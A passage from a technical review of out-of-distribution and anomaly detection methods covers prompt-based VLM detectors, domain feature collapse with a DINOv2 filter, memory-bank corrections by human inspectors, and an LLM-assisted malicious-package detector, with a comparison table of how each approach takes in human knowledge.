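Lee, Cao and colleagues (2025) found in *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection* that text-based detectors tolerate common image noise but are highly sensitive to how the prompts are phrased. Rewording a prompt therefore calls for the same kind of regression tests as editing a rule. They also plotted CLIP's image vectors and found texture photographs close to the ordinary ImageNet images. This fits the earlier results, in which MCM accepted 59.88% of the texture images, compared with 28.38% of the nature photographs.

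Han and colleagues try to reduce the guesswork by updating the outlier names during use. When the detector is confident that an image is OOD, the software looks up matching words in WordNet and adds them to the list. They report an average AUROC 1.71 points above earlier methods on ImageNet-1k with one training image per class. The updates happen without human work or review, so if the detector confidently rejected a new design of stop sign, the added words could make it reject more of them.

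### Features that training discards

A sign classifier doesn't have to learn what distinguishes signs from other objects, because every training image shows a sign. *Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) argues that training on a single domain, such as X-rays or satellite photographs, makes a network discard whatever all its images have in common.

Their proof divides an image x into class features x_y, which determine the label, and domain features x_d, which are independent of x_y. The network turns the image into a representation z, and they assume that training minimises

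I(x; z) − β I(z; y)

I(a; b) is the mutual information between a and b, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The first term penalises a complicated representation, the second rewards one that predicts the label y, and β sets the balance. Within a single domain, x_d doesn't help predict y. Keeping information about x_d raises the first term and leaves the second unchanged, so the best representation contains none of it, which means I(x_d; z) = 0.

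Real networks don't compress this thoroughly, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't measure the mutual information directly. Their claim that the collapse is inevitable also seems too strong in practice. The traffic-sign classifier was trained on a single domain, yet its MSP score separated signs from unrelated pictures with an AUROC of 99%. Its ImageNet pretraining may have helped.

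The effect can still be severe. A network trained on images of colon tissue had an FPR95 of 53.0% with MSP, averaged over eight sets of images from other domains, including handwritten digits and street scenes. (The abstract gives roughly this figure for the digits alone, but the figure for digits in the paper's detailed results is 38.2%.) The best evidence for the explanation comes from DINOv2, a model pretrained on a wide variety of images. A detector based on distance to the nearest training images had an FPR95 of 0.9% on other domains when it used DINOv2's original features. After DINOv2 was fine-tuned on the narrow datasets, the detector's FPR95 rose to 25.4%.

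Their remedy is to keep the original model as a filter in front of the ordinary detector:

1. DINOv2, left unchanged, computes the features of the new image.
2. The filter measures how far these features lie from those of the nearest training images.
3. If the distance is greater than for 99% of the training images, the system rejects the image.
4. Otherwise, an ordinary OOD detector examines it, using the features of the fine-tuned network.

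The table gives averages for ten datasets. The ordinary detector is nearest-neighbour distance, and the network is a fine-tuned ResNet-50. New classes are ones the researchers held out of training, such as forests in a satellite dataset.

| Detector | FPR95, other domains | FPR95, new classes in the same domain |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned network only | 25.8% | 64.4% |
| DINOv2 only | 0.9% | 79.7% |
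| DINOv2 filter, then fine-tuned network | 2.5% | 64.3% |

The filter almost solves the problem of inputs from other domains, but it doesn't help detect new classes. It does a similar job to the "is this a sign?" detector without needing any outliers, but it would probably also miss a blue stop sign, which is unlikely to look like it comes from a different domain.

The filter also depends on clean training data. An eleventh dataset, of rocks, contains oddities such as a photograph of a marble countertop. These made the distance threshold so large that FPR95 on other domains stayed at 52.5%. Lowering the share of training images that the filter must accept from 99% to 98% reduced FPR95 to 27.9%. An engineer can make that change in seconds, but needs OOD images to check whether it helps. When the filter rejects an image, the only explanation it provides is a distance.

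### Corrections from the factory floor

A quality engineer may be unable to write a rule for a normal toothbrush but can tell immediately whether a particular one is defective. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (Abbas, Abbas and Adhikari, 2026) uses these judgements to update an inspection system directly.

The system builds on PatchCore, which stores features of small patches from normal products in a "memory bank". A fixed pretrained network turns each new photograph into 784 patch vectors. For each patch, the system computes the average distance to the nine most similar entries in the bank, and the largest of the 784 results is the anomaly score. If the system raises an alarm and the engineer answers "normal", the system adds patches from that photograph to the bank. The update takes effect at once, without retraining.

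Adding every patch made some well-trained detectors worse, so the researchers recommend adding only those that are sufficiently unlike the existing entries. They tested the method on 15 kinds of product from MVTec AD, a public inspection dataset, and measured performance on images not used for the corrections. When the detectors started with only ten normal photographs of each product, the corrections significantly improved 12 of the 15 and harmed none. The corrections closed a median of 66% of the gap to a detector built from the full training set. On metal nuts, the corrected ten-photograph detector reached an AUROC of 92.7%, compared with 90.0% for an uncorrected detector built from the full training set.

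Some products needed many more reviews than others, with pills taking an average of 77 to close 61% of the gap. Among detectors that already had the full training set, corrections significantly harmed only the metal grid detector. Abbas and colleagues simulated the engineer with the dataset's true labels, so the results don't account for labeling mistakes. A real engineer who called a defect normal would add its patches to the bank, and the researchers expect such errors to do the most damage when the bank is small.

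An engineer's corrections can teach the system to accept something, but they are not effective at teaching it to reject something. When the engineer reports a missed defect, the system deletes nearby entries from the bank, but this had almost no effect. For a traffic-sign detector built this way, a few corrections might be enough to make it accept a new orange stop sign, with no colour labels or new rule. But the bank doesn't record which sign a patch came from, so the detector might also start treating orange patches on other signs as normal. If it had been accepting blue stop signs, reporting them would hardly help.

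A heat map shows the engineer which part of the product raised the score. That is more useful than a single number, although the engineer still has to work out what is wrong there.

### Security reports as a knowledge base

Much expert knowledge already exists as prose. IntelGuard, a system for finding malicious software packages, uses such prose without translating it into logic. Guo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Expert Reasoning and LLM Detection*, used a language model to extract 4,420 entries from 8,024 security reports. Each entry contains a piece of malicious code, the circumstances in which it runs, a description of what it does, the expert's reasons for calling it malicious, and signs to look for.

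One entry describes a package that posed as a library for Amazon's storage service. During installation, it extracted text hidden in an image file called logo.jpg and ran the text as a program. The expert reasoned that legitimate image processing never executes an image's contents as code. This is close to a rule, but it is a sentence and not a logical formula, so a solver can't check whether it contradicts another entry or list the cases it covers.

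To examine a new package, IntelGuard isolates the code around sensitive operations, such as sending data over the network, and has a language model summarise what that code does. It then retrieves the entries with the most similar code and behaviour, and the language model uses them to decide whether the new code is malicious. The output identifies the suspicious code, the past cases it resembles and the reasoning. IntelGuard explains its decisions more fully than the other alternatives do, although the model could apply an expert's reasoning to a case it doesn't fit.

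On 2,000 Python packages, IntelGuard was 99.0% accurate and wrongly flagged 0.5% of the harmless ones. A language model without the entries was 97.0% accurate. When the researchers disguised the code by renaming variables and making similar changes, IntelGuard's accuracy was 96.5% and the plain model's was 52.8%. The entries may not explain the whole difference, because IntelGuard also used a different model (GPT-4.1-mini instead of GPT-4o-mini) and isolated the relevant code first.

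Building the knowledge base cost $60.32, or about 1.4 cents per entry. That is near the bottom of Paulheim's range for statements that software extracts from existing sources, and both estimates leave out similar costs. The $60.32 covers processing the reports and extracting the entries, but not upkeep or what security companies had already paid analysts to write the reports. Guo and colleagues mention that new reports will require updates but give no cost for them.

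The $60.32 doesn't seem to include human checking either. Two experts each reviewed 300 entries. Among the entries both judged faithful to their reports, 89.6% of the distinctions between malicious and legitimate behaviour were accurate. If each review took five minutes, the experts spent 50 hours in total, which would have cost far more than the extraction. At the same speed, one person would need about 370 hours to check every entry.

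IntelGuard also differs from an OOD detector in that it looks for inputs that resemble known attacks, whereas an OOD detector must flag inputs that don't resemble any known data. A similar system for images could store sentences such as "stop signs are always red" and have a vision-language model apply them, but it would still depend on the model identifying the colour correctly.

### The options side by side

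The results in the table come from different datasets and tasks, so they can't be used to rank the methods. A dagger (†) marks an entry without direct evidence, either because it is inferred only from how the method works or because the studies didn't test it.

| Knowledge supplied as | What people provide | How they update it | Reason given for a rejection | Measured performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
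| Strict rules | formulas, and labels for every concept | add a rule or detector; correct or delete a rule† | the broken rule and the reported properties | AUROC 99.85% on signs, 92.19% on primates, both with an ensemble |
| Weighted rules | the same, plus ordinary data to fit the weights | edit the rules and refit the weights† | the broken rule and its weight | AUROC 99.89% on signs, 90.42% on faces, both with an ensemble |
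| Rules drafted by a language model | a description, a list of variables and a review | redraft and review† | the broken rule† | 16 of 18 formulas exactly right; OOD detection† |
| Example outliers | pictures of OOD inputs | add pictures and retrain one detector† | "not a sign" | AUROC 99.92% on signs with strict rules; without rules† |
| Class names | names and prompt wording | edit the list | no name matched well† | AUROC 91.49% on ImageNet-1k; 83.04% on near-OOD for a later method that also trains on a few images |
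| Pretrained features | ordinary images and a threshold | change the threshold or the images† | a large distance† | AUROC 99.2% on other domains, 75.8% on new classes |
| Single corrections | "normal" or "defect" for one image at a time | automatic after each answer | a heat map | 12 of 15 detectors improved from ten photographs; real engineers† |
| Text entries | documents and spot checks | process new documents† | similar past cases and written reasoning | 99.0% accuracy on software packages; images† |

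None of these studies compares the options on equal human effort, and most don't record it. Abbas and colleagues come closest. They found that their corrections helped about as much as using the same labels during training, but that compares two uses of one kind of knowledge. A fairer test would give separate teams 20 hours each to improve the same traffic-sign system, one with rules, one with outliers and one with prompts. The test images should include repainted signs as well as unrelated pictures, because unrelated pictures alone would favour the team using outliers.
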